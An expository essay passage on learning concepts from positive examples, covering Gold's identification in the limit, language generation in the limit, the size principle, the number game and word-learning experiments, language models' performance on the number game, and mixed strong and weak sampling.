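The most specific rule that fits the examples can accept only members of the concept and still never match the whole concept, however many examples the learner sees. In 1967 the computer scientist Mark Gold studied when a learner can reach the correct concept. In his setup, a teacher shows the members of a concept one at a time, in any order, as long as each member eventually appears. After each example the learner guesses a concept. The learner *identifies the concept in the limit* if, from some point on, its guess is always correct, even if it can't detect that it has reached that point.

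Gold proved that this is impossible in general, even for the sets of strings that finite automata, which are very simple machines, can recognise. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) explain the obstacle with integers in *Language Generation in the Limit*. Suppose the possible concepts are "0 and up", "−1 and up", "−2 and up" and so on, together with "all integers". The teacher shows 0, 1, 2, 3 and keeps going until the learner guesses "0 and up". If the learner never does, the true concept is "0 and up" and the learner has failed. Once the learner does, the teacher shows −1 and carries on upward until the learner guesses "−1 and up", then does the same with −2. If this continues forever, every integer appears, so the true concept is "all integers", and the learner has guessed wrong infinitely often.

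Dana Angluin worked out in 1980 exactly which families of concepts avoid this problem. Each concept needs a *tell-tale*, a finite set of its members that no narrower concept in the family contains, and a program must be able to list it. The numbers 16 and 23 are a tell-tale for the interval from 16 to 23, because every interval that contains both also contains everything between them. In Gold's example, "all whole numbers" has no tell-tale, because any finite set has a lowest number, say −40, and the narrower concept "−40 and up" contains the whole set.

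A learner can identify any concept from a finite list of candidates, but it may not know in advance how many examples it will need. In another of Kleinberg and Mullainathan's examples, the candidates are "all strings" and "strings of even length". The teacher can show any number of even-length strings before showing an odd-length one. The learner's best policy is to guess "even length" until it sees an odd-length string.

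Linguists who study how children learn grammar call this policy the *subset principle*, which says that a learner with only positive examples should guess the narrowest language that fits. English speakers say "give the library a book" and "give a book to the library", but only "donate a book to the library". A child who assumed that both patterns work for every verb of giving would never hear a sentence that contradicted the assumption, while a child who started with the narrower grammar could widen it on hearing new sentences. Kleinberg and Mullainathan describe a program that can get stuck with too broad a guess in the same way. It works down a list of languages and moves on only when an example contradicts the current one, so if it reaches a language that properly contains the true one, it stays there forever.

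The size principle avoids the trap because a long run of even-length strings would be a suspicious coincidence if the concept were "all strings". This reasoning fails with Gold's teacher, who may withhold the odd-length strings until the learner wrongly concludes that the concept is "even-length strings".

### Producing members without identifying the concept

In the example with "−40 and up", a learner that follows the subset principle never identifies "all whole numbers", yet every number it accepts is a member. Kleinberg and Mullainathan built a theory on this difference between identifying a concept and producing members of it. They kept Gold's teacher but required the learner to produce, after each example, a member of the concept that the teacher hasn't shown. The learner *generates in the limit* if, from some point on, everything it produces meets this requirement. They proved that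 one algorithm can do this for every countable list of infinite concepts, including lists on which identification is impossible, in whatever order the teacher presents the examples.

They start with the closure, the set of things included in every concept that fits the examples. The learner can safely produce anything in the closure that it hasn't already seen. With arithmetic progressions, such as 3, 7, 11 and so on, two examples i < j are enough to find a new safe number. Every progression that contains both also contains j plus the gap between them, so the learner can produce that number without knowing the true progression.

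The closure can also contain nothing beyond the examples. Suppose each concept is a progression plus an arbitrary finite set of stray numbers. The examples so far could all be strays, so no unseen number belongs to every concept that fits, and the general algorithm has to guess.

1. At step t, take the first t concepts on the list and drop those that don't fit the examples.
2. Call a concept *critical* if it lies inside every fitting concept that comes before it on the list.
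3. Produce a new member of the last critical concept.

Suppose the list is "all positive whole numbers", "multiples of 3", "even numbers" and "multiples of 4", and the truth is "even numbers". After 12, 24, 36 and 48, all four concepts fit. The last critical one is "multiples of 3", since neither later concept lies inside it. The algorithm produces 3, which is a mistake. The next example, 8, rules out the multiples of 3. Now "even numbers" is critical, and so is "multiples of 4", which lies inside it. The algorithm produces 4, which is valid, and makes no more mistakes. Similarly, in the general proof, each earlier concept that fails to contain the true one eventually conflicts with an example. The true concept then stays critical, and every critical concept after it on the list is a subset of it.

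The closure would have done better here, because 60 belongs to all four concepts and so was safe from the start. Kleinberg and Mullainathan show that, for any finite list of concepts, the closure is enough once the learner has seen some fixed number of distinct examples.

Before that point, mistakes may be unavoidable. If two concepts share only n members, the teacher can present all the shared ones, wait for the learner to commit to one concept, and then reveal that the target is the other. Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold (2026) prove in *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* that on a list of N concepts an algorithm can make at most log₂ N mistakes in total, rounded down. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2025) show in *Language Generation* that there are also computational barriers to efficient generation, even though generation is always possible in principle.

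The other drawback is a loss of breadth. In the example above, the algorithm would produce only multiples of 4 until the teacher showed an even number not divisible by 4. *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives more extreme cases. If the concept is the positive whole numbers, a generator that produces only powers of 10 is always valid. So is an English generator that keeps repeating one short sentence, adding another "very" each time.

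Researchers measure breadth by listing a concept's members in order of importance and asking what share of the early ones the generator produces before the teacher shows them. On some lists the original algorithm's share falls to zero, according to *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026). Jon Kleinberg and Fan Wei raised the guaranteed share to 1/8 and then to 1/2. No deterministic algorithm can do better than 1/2, because the teacher can always show the next member on the list that neither side has given yet. Cai and colleagues show that a randomised algorithm can reach 1 − 1/e, about 63%, if the teacher can't react to its output.

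A valid generator need not be narrow overall, but validity can still force it to leave gaps. Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, require good coverage in every large region of the concept. For some lists, every algorithm that is eventually valid can be made to leave large regions almost empty. Accepting more errors doesn't always help. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) constructs a list on which breadth stays at zero at every tolerated error rate.

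### The sixth burrito

Making a sixth burrito is a generation task. The machine needs to produce one new member of the concept and doesn't have to know the concept's exact boundary. A narrow rule does little harm here, because a machine that only makes hot bean burritos lacks variety but still makes burritos.

Early mistakes are a bigger problem. Generation in the limit permits any finite number of them, and the learner can't tell when they have stopped. For a list of 144 concepts, the logarithmic bound is seven mistakes. That is excellent for a text generator, but seven mistakes could harm someone who eats the output. With only five examples and a risk of poisoning, the machine should produce only what is in the closure, meaning the items included in every concept that fits the examples. In the burrito table, that allows a hot chicken burrito in a tortilla with no toxin. If nothing new qualifies,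 the machine can ask for another example.

The teacher's examples are of *safe* burritos, which matters because a machine that learns "burrito" and "harmful" as two separate concepts faces a harder task. In *Safe Language Generation in the Limit*, Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos (2026) study a generator that must produce members of a concept while avoiding a harmful subset. They prove that this is at least as hard as identification, so the general guarantee that generation is always possible no longer applies.

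The closure's guarantee also depends on the true concept being among the hypotheses. The obvious way to ensure this is to add more hypotheses, but each addition can only shrink what they all agree on. With the 144 rules, two examples were enough for the machine to approve the chicken burrito. If the machine considers every possible set of the 36 kinds, exactly half of the sets that fit the examples include any given kind it hasn't seen, so the chicken burrito has no more support than the one with botulinum.

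## What the number game shows

The size principle began as a theory of how people generalise, and the number game was an early test of it. If people narrow their guesses as the principle predicts, a machine that follows it should interpret examples much as a human teacher expects. People do narrow their guesses, but usually less than the principle predicts, and some of their habits don't fit it at all.

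### Eight people and thirty test numbers

In Tenenbaum's experiment, eight people played the number game after being told that the examples were chosen at random. They rated how likely the computer program was to accept each of 30 test numbers. The trials with one example came first so that the later trials, which gave four, wouldn't influence them. The four examples either fitted a simple mathematical rule or were just close together.

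| Examples | How people rated other numbers |
|---|---|
| 16 alone, or 60 alone | Fairly similar ratings for most numbers. After 16, 8 rated a little above 9, and 17 above 87. After 60, 50 rated a little above 51. |
| 16, 8, 2, 64, or 60, 80, 10, 30 | Near 1 for powers of two (or multiples of ten) and near 0 for everything else. |
| 16, 23, 19, 20, or 60, 52, 57, 55 | Ratings fell with distance, dropping below one half about 2 or 3 beyond the highest or lowest example. |

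The examples 60, 80, 10 and 30 fit both "multiples of ten" and "multiples of five". There are 10 multiples of ten up to 100 and 20 multiples of five, so the size principle favours multiples of ten by 2^4, or 16 to 1. If both rules started out equally likely, "multiples of five" would have a probability of about 6%, which is consistent with ratings near 0.

Tenenbaum compared the ratings with a Bayesian model whose 5,083 hypotheses were all either mathematical rules or intervals. Its two adjustable settings were the share of the prior that went to mathematical rules and the typical length of an interval. The model's predictions accounted for 91% of the variation in people's average ratings (R² = 0.91).

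Without the size principle, every hypothesis that fitted the examples kept its prior weight, and R² fell to 0.74. This version did well after one example, when size makes only a modest difference, but it generalized too broadly after four.

Another version kept the size principle but used only the smallest hypothesis that fit the examples instead of averaging over hypotheses, much like choosing the most specific rule in a version space. Its R² was only 0.47. It predicted people's answers well when the four examples fitted a mathematical rule, but it was too narrow everywhere else. Given only 16, it rejected every other number, because the smallest hypothesis is the interval containing just 16. Given 16, 23, 19 and 20, it rejected 24, which people thought more likely than not to belong.

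The experiment was small, and the two adjustable settings helped the full model fit the data. The instructions also gave people a good reason to assume strong sampling, so the results don't show what people assume when nobody tells them where the examples came from.

### A larger test

Bigelow and Piantadosi (2016) published a much larger dataset of 272,700 yes-or-no answers from 606 people. It has 255 sets of one to four examples, and people judged every number from 1 to 100 against each set, giving about eleven answers per question. The underlying concepts ranged from familiar ones, such as the even numbers, to strange ones, such as numbers one more than a power of two.

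People narrowed their guesses in this dataset too. Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences*, found the rule that best matched the majority's answers for 146 of the sets. The more examples people had seen, the more often this was the smallest rule that fitted the examples. Given 93, 43, 83 and 53, people strongly preferred "ends in 3", which has 10 members, to "odd numbers", which has 50. But they chose the smallest rule less consistently than a Bayesian learner with the size principle. The analysis used 33 mathematical rules and no intervals, so it could not match answers to a range such as "numbers around 50".

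*Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* repeats Tenenbaum's comparison on the larger dataset. It measures the gap between a model's predictions and people's by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two sets of predictions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap.

| Model | Eight people in 1999: R² (higher is better) | Larger dataset: divergence (lower is better) |
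|---|---|---|
| Size principle and averaging | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| Averaging without the size principle | 0.74 | 0.33 |
| Most probable hypothesis only | not tested | 0.60 |
| Smallest hypothesis only | 0.47 | 0.66 |

On the larger dataset, the model without the size principle did slightly better than the standard one. This result depends on which settings the researchers tuned, so it is not enough to conclude that people hardly use the size principle. In the full model, they tuned the prior share for mathematical rules and a noise level that allows for stray examples and answers. With 90% of the prior on rules and 15% noise, the full model's divergence fell to 0.30. The study reports the reduced models only with fixed settings, so these figures don't show whether the size principle would help if both models were tuned.

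The size principle also has a weaker effect in this dataset than in a long lesson, because no set has more than four examples and some have only one.

Averaging over hypotheses made a much bigger difference than the size principle in both datasets, but that doesn't prove that each person averages. When half the answers to a question are "yes", everyone may be unsure, or half the people may be confident of one rule and half of another.

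People may also consider far fewer hypotheses than Tenenbaum's model does. Ellis (2023), in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*, used a language model to suggest concepts in ordinary English for each set of examples in Tenenbaum's experiment, then weighted the suggestions by size and by a prior tuned to human ratings. With only 50 to 100 suggestions, this method closely matched people's average ratings, and Ellis estimates that one person might need only a couple of dozen. The fit was poor when the method drew concepts without using the examples. So the size principle can describe people's judgments quite well, provided that they think of the right hypotheses.

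### Where people depart from the principle

Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026), in *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, estimated how much of people's behavior Tenenbaum's Bayesian model fails to predict. They trained a neural network to imitate the model on 100,000 artificial games, then trained it further on people's answers to 178 of the 255 sets. On 51 sets the network had never seen, the Bayesian model's predictions had a correlation of 0.66 with the share of people who said yes, while the network's had a correlation of 0.81. A network trained only on people's answers reached 0.54, so the Bayesian model captures something useful about how people think.

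A correlation of 0.66 corresponds to an R² of about 0.44, less than half the R² Tenenbaum found. Some of the drop must be noise, because with eleven answers per question, chance alone produces a typical error of about 0.15 when people are evenly split, and less when they mostly agree. The tuned network's typical error was 0.15, so it may have little room to improve. The Bayesian model's error was twice as large.

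The examples 66 and 78 show one way the model goes wrong. Both are multiples of six, and there are only 16 of those up to 100, compared with 50 even numbers. Two examples therefore favour "multiples of six" over "even numbers" by (50/16)^2, or about 10 to 1. The Bayesian model gives the two rules probabilities of 53% and 5%. People mostly don't narrow this far. When Lake and colleagues broke the tuned network's predictions down into rules, "even numbers" had a weight of 46%. The predictions also reflected "numbers ending in 6", which 78 should have ruled out.

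The result was similar for the examples 8, 80 and 48. The Bayesian model assigns 89% probability to "multiples of eight", but people also accepted other even numbers, numbers ending in 8 and everything in the eighties. The tuned network did not predict that people would accept numbers in the eighties.

People may not think of "multiples of six" when they see 78, which a Bayesian model could represent with a lower prior for that rule. But when Lake and colleagues let the model learn a separate prior for each of its 5,084 hypotheses, the correlation rose only to 0.67. It rose to 0.78 when they also let the model learn how likely each number was to appear under each hypothesis, instead of making all members equally likely. This suggests that much of the problem is in the likelihood, which is where the size principle operates. However, the freer model has more than half a million adjustable values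 and can change which numbers a concept covers as well as how much size matters, so this isn't a clean test of the principle.

In *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation*, Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) used the same dataset but had AI agents write models of the number game, criticise them and write better ones. The model that best predicted the remaining answers is still a Bayesian learner, but it treats each example as weaker evidence than an ideal learner would. To illustrate, if each example counted for half as much, the examples 16, 8, 2 and 64 would favour powers of two over even numbers by about 70 to 1 instead of 4,800 to 1. That is still decisive, but with 66 and 78 the odds in favour of multiples of six would be about 3 to 1 instead of 10 to 1.

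It is hard to say how much of the improvement comes from discounting the examples, because the winning model differed in other ways too. It gave some broad concepts, such as "numbers above 50", a higher prior. It also better predicted that people who have seen a single number tend to accept its factors. Lake and colleagues added a setting that adjusts how confident the Bayesian model is in its conclusions, but it made little difference to their results.

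The order of the examples also affects people's guesses. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues, 2026) models an experiment by Thaker and colleagues in which people saw seven numbers one at a time. When the sequence began 30, 31, 33, people settled on numbers around 30 and kept that guess as 24, 21, 36 and 39 followed. When 31 came second to last, they settled on multiples of three and ignored the 31. The size principle can't produce this effect, because it multiplies the likelihoods of the examples, and the product is the same in any order. A strict Bayesian learner would also drop "multiples of three" as soon as it saw 31.

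Early examples had more influence on people who had to memorise other numbers at the same time. Piriyakulkij and colleagues reproduced both effects with a model that keeps a limited set of hypotheses and revises them after each example. They imitated the distraction by cutting the set from 70 hypotheses to 20. If people work this way, a teacher can convey two different concepts with the same seven examples.

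### Language models in the same game

The language models tested most thoroughly on the number game are now old. *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* gave all 255 sets to OpenAI's o1-mini, ten times each. After one example, o1-mini rarely accepted any other number. It generalised more with more examples, and after four its answers were about as close to the standard Bayesian model's as people's were.

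The Bayesian variant closest to o1-mini was *maximum likelihood*, which uses only the smallest hypothesis, with a divergence of 0.42. Given a single example, both o1-mini and maximum likelihood accept only that example. The variant without the size principle was the furthest from o1-mini, at 0.65. For people, the order was reversed.

The other models in the study showed less structure. A version of GPT-4o generalised somewhat, but DeepSeek-V3 largely failed to go beyond the examples. Meta's LLaMA-3-8B sometimes accepted nearly every number and sometimes accepted none.

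Padmanabhan and colleagues found mostly the opposite error in five models: Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. When the researchers simply asked whether the program would also produce a given number, the models usually answered yes. Llama-3-8B answered yes to 85% of questions, compared with 24% for people. Extra examples mostly didn't move the models towards smaller rules, although GPT-4o improved slightly with three or four.

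GPT-4o did much better when the prompt listed the properties of each number, for example that 64 is even, a perfect square and a power of two. It then narrowed its guesses about as much as people did. It could already identify nearly all of these properties when asked separately, but it hadn't used them to compare hypotheses until the prompt listed them.

All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and there is less evidence about the much stronger ones that have replaced them. *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran 258 psychology experiments on 50 language models and describes one question from the number game in detail. The examples were 15, 39 and 35, and the question was whether 41 was likely to come next. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 said yes in every run, on the grounds that all the numbers were odd. Only two of eleven people agreed.

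The standard Bayesian account would also accept 41, even though the models look too broad for doing so. 41 belongs if the concept is "odd numbers", and if the concept is an interval, the formula for healthy cholesterol readings gives 41 a probability of belonging of (1 + 2/24)^−2, or 85%. Wu and colleagues suggest that people were partly thinking of "numbers in the teens and thirties". That concept has 20 members, so three examples favour it over "odd numbers" by (50/20)^3, or about 16 to 1. People may therefore have been applying the size principle to a concept that Tenenbaum's hypothesis space doesn't contain.

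Wu and colleagues chose this question because people and models disagreed sharply on it, so it doesn't show how newer models play in general. Across all the text experiments, the best model's answers had an average R² of 0.59 with people's, compared with about 0.93 expected between two groups of people.

### Human guesses and machine goals

How far people narrow their interpretation of the examples depends on which concepts come to mind. They need only a few examples to settle on a smaller concept that is familiar and easy to spot, such as powers of two or numbers ending in 3. When the smaller concept takes some arithmetic to notice, as with multiples of six, many people stay with the broader one. People also narrow more slowly when the candidate concepts are overlapping intervals, as the size principle predicts.

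Even a perfect fit to these guesses would not show that a machine should use the size principle. As Ellis points out, there is no correct answer to whether 30 belongs to the same concept as 60. The fits measure agreement with people, and people could all be making the same mistake. The justification for the size principle is strong sampling, which was part of the instructions in Tenenbaum's experiment. If a teacher picks examples in some other way, people may still narrow their guesses out of habit, and a machine that imitates them will make the same mistakes.

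Players in the number game also face no penalty for a wrong "yes", so their answers show what they find plausible, not what they would risk acting on. They often err by accepting too much, which is the more dangerous mistake. If the true concept behind 8, 80 and 48 is "multiples of eight", a machine that copies people will wrongly accept most numbers from 80 to 89.

Human guesses are still useful evidence about what a human teacher means. Someone who offers 66 and 78 as examples may well mean even numbers without having noticed that both are multiples of six. A machine that confidently settled on multiples of six would reject 34 of the 50 numbers the teacher wanted. It could avoid this by learning from people which concepts they find natural, as Ellis's program does with its tuned prior.

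## What word-learning experiments show

In the number game, people knew that the examples were random, but someone learning a word usually doesn't know this. Suppose a child hears an adult call a passing dalmatian a "fep". The word could mean dalmatians, dogs or animals, and no number of further dalmatians would rule out the two broader meanings. If people still settle on "dalmatians" after seeing several, they may be applying the size principle without being told how the speaker chose the examples.

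### One dalmatian or three

In *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* (2007), Xu and Tenenbaum tested how people generalize a new word from examples. They asked 22 students to help Mr Frog, a puppet who speaks another language, find the objects he wanted. On each trial, the students saw photographs of one or three objects labelled with a new word ("Here are three feps") and picked out the other feps from 24 more photographs. When the examples included a dalmatian, the 24 photographs showed two more dalmatians, two other dogs, four other animals, and 16 vegetables and vehicles. Similar trials used green peppers and yellow trucks.

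Xu and Tenenbaum also tested two groups of 36 three- and four-year-olds with real toys. Children in the first group chose freely from all 24 toys, and many picked only a few. With the second group, the experimenter held up ten toys one at a time and asked, "Is this a fep?" The table shows how often the adults and the second group of children extended the word, averaged over animals, vegetables and vehicles.

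| Examples of the new word | Adults: other dogs | Adults: other animals | Children: other dogs | Children: other animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dog | 76% | 9% | 40% | 17% |
| Three dogs of the same breed | 16% | 1% | 6% | 0% |
| Three dogs of different breeds | 91% | 4% | 75% | 8% |
| Three different animals | 91% | 87% | 88% | 62% |

The first two rows show that after adults saw two more dogs of the same breed, they extended the word to dogs of other breeds 16% of the time, down from 76%. They still extended it to dogs of that breed about 95% of the time.

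Three dalmatians fit the same meanings as one, so a learner that only discards hypotheses would have no reason to change its answer. A learner that tracks which features go with the word would have no reason to either, since the features of dogs and of dalmatians have both appeared with it every time. This makes the task a cleaner test of the size principle than the number game, where extra examples often eliminated some rules.

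The second group of children also showed that they narrow a word's meaning because they see more examples, not because they hear the word more often. The experimenter said the word three times to every child, naming either one toy three times or three toys once each. Only the children who saw three toys narrowed the meaning.

### A tree of candidate meanings

Xu and Tenenbaum needed a hypothesis space to get predictions from the size principle. They asked the same adults to rate the similarity of pairs of the objects from 1 to 9, and built a tree from the average ratings. The procedure joins the most similar objects into a cluster, then keeps joining the next most similar objects or clusters until one cluster contains everything. Nearly every cluster is a candidate meaning, and some correspond to ordinary words, such as "dalmatian", "dog", "mammal" and "animal".

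The tree also provides the likelihood and the prior. A cluster's height, which is the average dissimilarity of its members, is used in place of its size because the number of dogs in the world is unavailable. The likelihood of n examples is 1/(height + 0.05)^n, where the small constant keeps the tightest clusters from getting an infinite likelihood. The prior is proportional to the gap in height between a cluster and the next one up, which favours clusters whose members are distinct from other objects. "Dogs" gets nearly six times the prior of a slightly smaller cluster containing only the dogs with a lot of white on them.

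Jenkins, Samuelson and colleagues (2015), in *Non-Bayesian Noun Generalization in 3- to 5-Year-Old Children*, work through an example with this model. After one Labrador is called a "fep", the model gives a terrier a 71% chance of also being a fep. After three Labradors, the chance is 12%. The two extra Labradors reduce the odds by a factor of about 18, or a factor of roughly 4 for each.

The basic model's predictions had a correlation of 0.89 with the adults' choices, but after one example the model extended the word to other dogs too rarely. Xu and Tenenbaum then multiplied the prior by ten for "dog", "pepper" and "truck", which are *basic-level* categories, the ones adults normally use to name things. This raised the correlation to 0.99. The extra preference for basic-level categories didn't improve the fit to the children's choices, where the correlation was 0.91 without it and 0.89 with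 it. Adults may have learned the preference from long experience of how people use words.

The 0.99 overstates the fit a little. Xu and Tenenbaum chose the factor of ten to fit the data. They also told people to rate similarity by the same aspects of the objects that had mattered in the word task, so the tree is not independent of the choices it is used to predict.

As in the number game, the model fitted adults' answers less well without the size principle or without hypothesis averaging. Without averaging, its all-or-nothing predictions were the same for one dalmatian as for three dogs of different breeds, but adults were more willing to include other dogs after seeing the three breeds.

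### Dalmatians one at a time

Outside a laboratory, people seldom see three dalmatians side by side while somebody names them. Spencer, Perone and colleagues (2011), in *Learning Words*, first repeated the adult experiment with 19 people, showing all the examples together. The effect replicated, with people accepting 48% of the other dogs after one dalmatian and 11% after three. The effect reversed when 20 new people saw the three dalmatians in turn, for one second each, in a repeating loop. They accepted 31% of the other dogs after one dalmatian and 53% after three.

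Another group saw six dalmatians one at a time in the same place on the screen, to make their differences easier to notice. They accepted 52% of the other dogs, compared with 40% after one dalmatian, but the difference could be due to chance. The size principle predicts much more narrowing from six examples than from three. In the Labrador example, the terrier's chance would fall from 12% to well under 1%.

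Spencer and colleagues attribute both results to memory and comparison. When three green peppers are side by side, people can notice that each has a dark green patch near the stem, and they reject peppers without one. When the peppers appear one at a time, people remember a general light green and also accept a yellowish-green pepper. This explanation also fits the result for the children who heard one toy named three times, since a single toy gives them nothing to compare.

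But the order of the trials had changed too. Xu and Tenenbaum's adults saw all the single examples before any set of three. In the experiments where the effect reversed or disappeared, people saw the sets of three (or six) dalmatians first. *Still Suspicious* (Lewis and Frank, 2018) separated the two changes in 12 online experiments with 50 people each. The experiments also varied how the trials were grouped and whether the same words were reused, but neither made a reliable difference.

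The table gives the size of the effect as Cohen's d, the difference between the two average rates divided by the typical spread among people. A positive number means people accepted fewer other dogs after three dalmatians than after one. By convention, an effect of 0.8 or more is large.

| How the dalmatians appeared | Single examples came first | Sets of three came first |
|---|---|---|
| Together | 1.10 to 1.27 | −0.04 to 0.02 |
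| One at a time | 1.24 to 1.43 | −0.43 to −0.18 |

The two exact replications of Xu and Tenenbaum's method gave effect sizes (d) of 1.27 and 1.20. Lewis and Frank also reproduced the reversal when they copied Spencer and colleagues' method exactly, with a d of −0.43. Across all the experiments, trial order made a large difference, and timing made no reliable difference on its own. But the reversal occurred only when the sets of three came first and the dalmatians were shown one at a time.

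When sets of three came first, d was near zero because people narrowed and then stayed narrow for the single examples. Lewis and Frank suggest that people treated the trials as one continuing conversation, so a single dalmatian that came later counted as a fourth example. A Bayesian learner that made the same assumption would also stay narrow.

This account does not easily explain why it made no difference whether the later dalmatian had the same name as the first three. If "wug" names three dalmatians and "dax" names another, a learner has no obvious reason to count them together. Lewis and Frank point out that nobody tested people on the words, so people may not have paid attention to them. In that case, they may have been working out what the task required more than what a word meant.

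Trial order doesn't account for everything in the 2011 results either. Spencer and colleagues ran two supplementary experiments in which the sets of three came first but the dalmatians appeared together. People accepted 25% and 16% of the other dogs after one dalmatian, and 17% and 11% after three. Spencer and colleagues counted these as replications of the original effect, but the gap had shrunk from 38 percentage points to 8 and 4, much as Lewis and Frank's account would predict. The 53% is harder to explain by order, because those people also saw the sets of three first. The obvious difference between them and the people who accepted 17% and 11% is the timing of the dalmatians.

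Lewis and Frank saw a similar rise in their data. Their explanation, which they call highly speculative, is that showing the dalmatians one after another made the task more confusing, so people fell back on the everyday category "dog".

Yet three dalmatians shown one at a time narrowed people's guesses as strongly as three shown together when people had already done the trials with a single example. Those people could compare trials, and may have taken the change from one dalmatian to three as a hint. Lewis and Frank recommend giving each person only one kind of trial, which removes that hint. Xu and Tenenbaum had done this with the children, who still narrowed their guesses, although the toys were all in view at the same time.

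### Children who know more categories

The size principle can favour "Labrador" over "dog" only if the learner has both concepts, so children who know more categories should interpret a new word more narrowly. Jenkins and colleagues checked that the Bayesian model makes this prediction by simulating 1,000 children and removing categories one at a time from what each child knew. The predicted narrowing shrank steadily as categories were removed.

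Jenkins and colleagues then repeated Xu and Tenenbaum's second children's experiment with 41 children aged three and a half to five, and asked parents which names for the toys their child knew. Overall, the children interpreted the word more narrowly after three Labradors than after one, but the effect was only about a third as large as in the original. When the researchers split the children in half by how many categories they knew, only the less knowledgeable half narrowed the meaning. Those children chose other dogs 26% of the time after one example and never after three.

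Some children may not have realised that the three Labradors were different toys, so Jenkins and colleagues put coloured tape on two of them and tested 23 more children with the sets of three. The less knowledgeable children accepted 6% of the other dogs. The more knowledgeable ones accepted 35%, compared with 25% for similar children who had seen one example, though that increase could be due to chance.

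Since adults narrow strongly, these results suggest that the tendency weakens as children learn more categories and later returns. A Bayesian model could explain the weakening if the more knowledgeable children had already picked up the adult preference for everyday categories. But that preference should also make them extend a word more widely after one example, and they did so at about the same rate as the other children (25% against 26%). Jenkins and colleagues could not make the model fit even when they rebuilt its tree from children's own similarity judgments. They suggest adding children's knowledge of word forms to the model.

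The evidence is thin, however. Each half of the one-example group contained only about ten children, and both experiments used that group for comparison, so the second isn't a fully independent replication of the first. The evidence still counts against the simple account that children become better Bayesian learners as their vocabulary grows.

### Narrowing without reasoning about samples

In 2021 Jenkins, Samuelson and colleagues, in *Learning Words in Space and Time*, turned Spencer and colleagues' verbal explanation into a working model of how groups of brain cells might respond. The model places objects along a line, with similar ones close together, and each object in view produces a peak of activity at its position on that line. Active cells excite their near neighbours and suppress cells a little further away.

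1. One dalmatian produces a fairly wide peak. The activity from another dog often overlaps with it enough to trigger a new peak, and the model then accepts that dog as a fep.
2. Three dalmatians together produce three peaks close to each other. Each suppresses the edges of the others, so they become narrower, and other dogs no longer overlap enough.
3. Three dalmatians in turn never suppress each other, so each peak stays wide. Because the dalmatians differ slightly, their peaks cover a little more of the line than one dalmatian's would, and the model accepts more dogs than it does after one.

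The model therefore produces both the original effect and its reversal without representing the number of dogs in the world or how a teacher picks examples.

The neural model also fits the 2011 data better than the Bayesian model does. Its typical error was 17 percentage points on the experiments with one and three examples, compared with 21 for the Bayesian model. On the experiment with six examples, which Jenkins and colleagues had not used for tuning, its error was 14 points and the Bayesian model's was 21. They had tuned 19 of the neural model's settings by hand, compared with two of the Bayesian model's, but the neural model still scored better on measures that penalise extra settings.

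They also tried a version of the Bayesian model that counts several examples as one, in case people thought the dalmatians shown one after another were the same dog. This change can stop the model from narrowing, but no setting can make it accept more dogs after three dalmatians than after one.

Lewis and Frank's experiments are a serious problem for the neural model, though. It predicts that dalmatians shown one at a time should never narrow people's guesses, whatever the order of the trials. Lewis and Frank found strong narrowing in all three experiments where the dalmatians were shown this way and the single-example trials came first. The neural model treats each trial separately, so it can't produce an effect of trial order. Xu and Tenenbaum's model also treats each word separately, and would need something like Lewis and Frank's idea of a continuing conversation to explain the effect.

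### Copying people or copying the principle

There is good evidence that adults narrow a word's meaning when they see several similar examples. The effect appeared in all six of Lewis and Frank's experiments that began with single examples, with an effect size (d) above 1 each time. The evidence is much weaker that adults do this by reasoning about how someone sampled the examples, because simply comparing the examples could have led to the same choices in the original experiments. Experiments that vary who chose the examples test that reasoning more directly.

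The difference matters for a machine that learns by imitating people how narrowly to read a goal. Suppose a teacher shows five burritos, all wrapped in foil and free of toxins. Someone comparing them by eye will notice the foil and may reject a burrito wrapped in paper. They can't see that the burritos are free of toxins, so the comparison gives them no reason to reject one that isn't. A machine trained on photographs to reproduce such judgments could learn to reject paper wrappers without learning to reject toxins. A machine that applies the size principle could give the foil too much weight too, but it would also count the five burritos as evidence that the goal excludes toxins, provided that it can represent toxins and knows the examples contain none.

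The two mechanisms also respond differently to information about the teacher. If a machine that reasons about sampling learns that the teacher grabbed the five nearest burritos, it should give the foil less weight. A machine that compares the examples would still pick out the foil, because the burritos look as similar as before.

An engineer can avoid copying the wrong mechanism by writing the size principle directly into the machine, as the designers of some robot learners have done. Under the formula, five burritos shown on five different days are as informative as five on one tray. But people's guesses in the experiments sometimes changed with the timing, so a teacher who shows one burrito a day may expect the machine to generalize more broadly from the examples than it does.

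## When the examples were not drawn from the concept

A machine that applies the size principle perfectly can still go wrong if its examples are not random draws from the concept, and few people would choose examples at random. An operator who needs ten burritos buys them from the nearest shop. The operator might also photograph one burrito several times, label one wrongly, or pick unusual ones to make a point. A learner that assumes strong sampling treats all of these examples as random draws from the concept.

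### Between strong and weak sampling

Navarro, Dry and Lee (2012), in *Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization*, proposed a likelihood that mixes strong and weak sampling. With probability θ, the teacher draws an example from the concept. Otherwise the teacher picks it without regard to the concept from U, the set of everything the teacher could have shown. For an example that belongs to concept h, the likelihood is

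θ/|h| + (1 − θ)/|U|

and for anything outside h it is 0. Setting θ to 1 gives strong sampling, and setting it to 0 gives weak sampling. In the number game, U is the numbers from 1 to 100, and the table shows how θ changes the odds in favour of "powers of two" over "even numbers".

| θ | Odds after one example | Odds after 16, 8, 2 and 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3 to 1 | 4,800 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 5.9 to 1 | 1,200 to 1 |
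| 0.1 | 2.3 to 1 | 30 to 1 |
| 0 | even | even |

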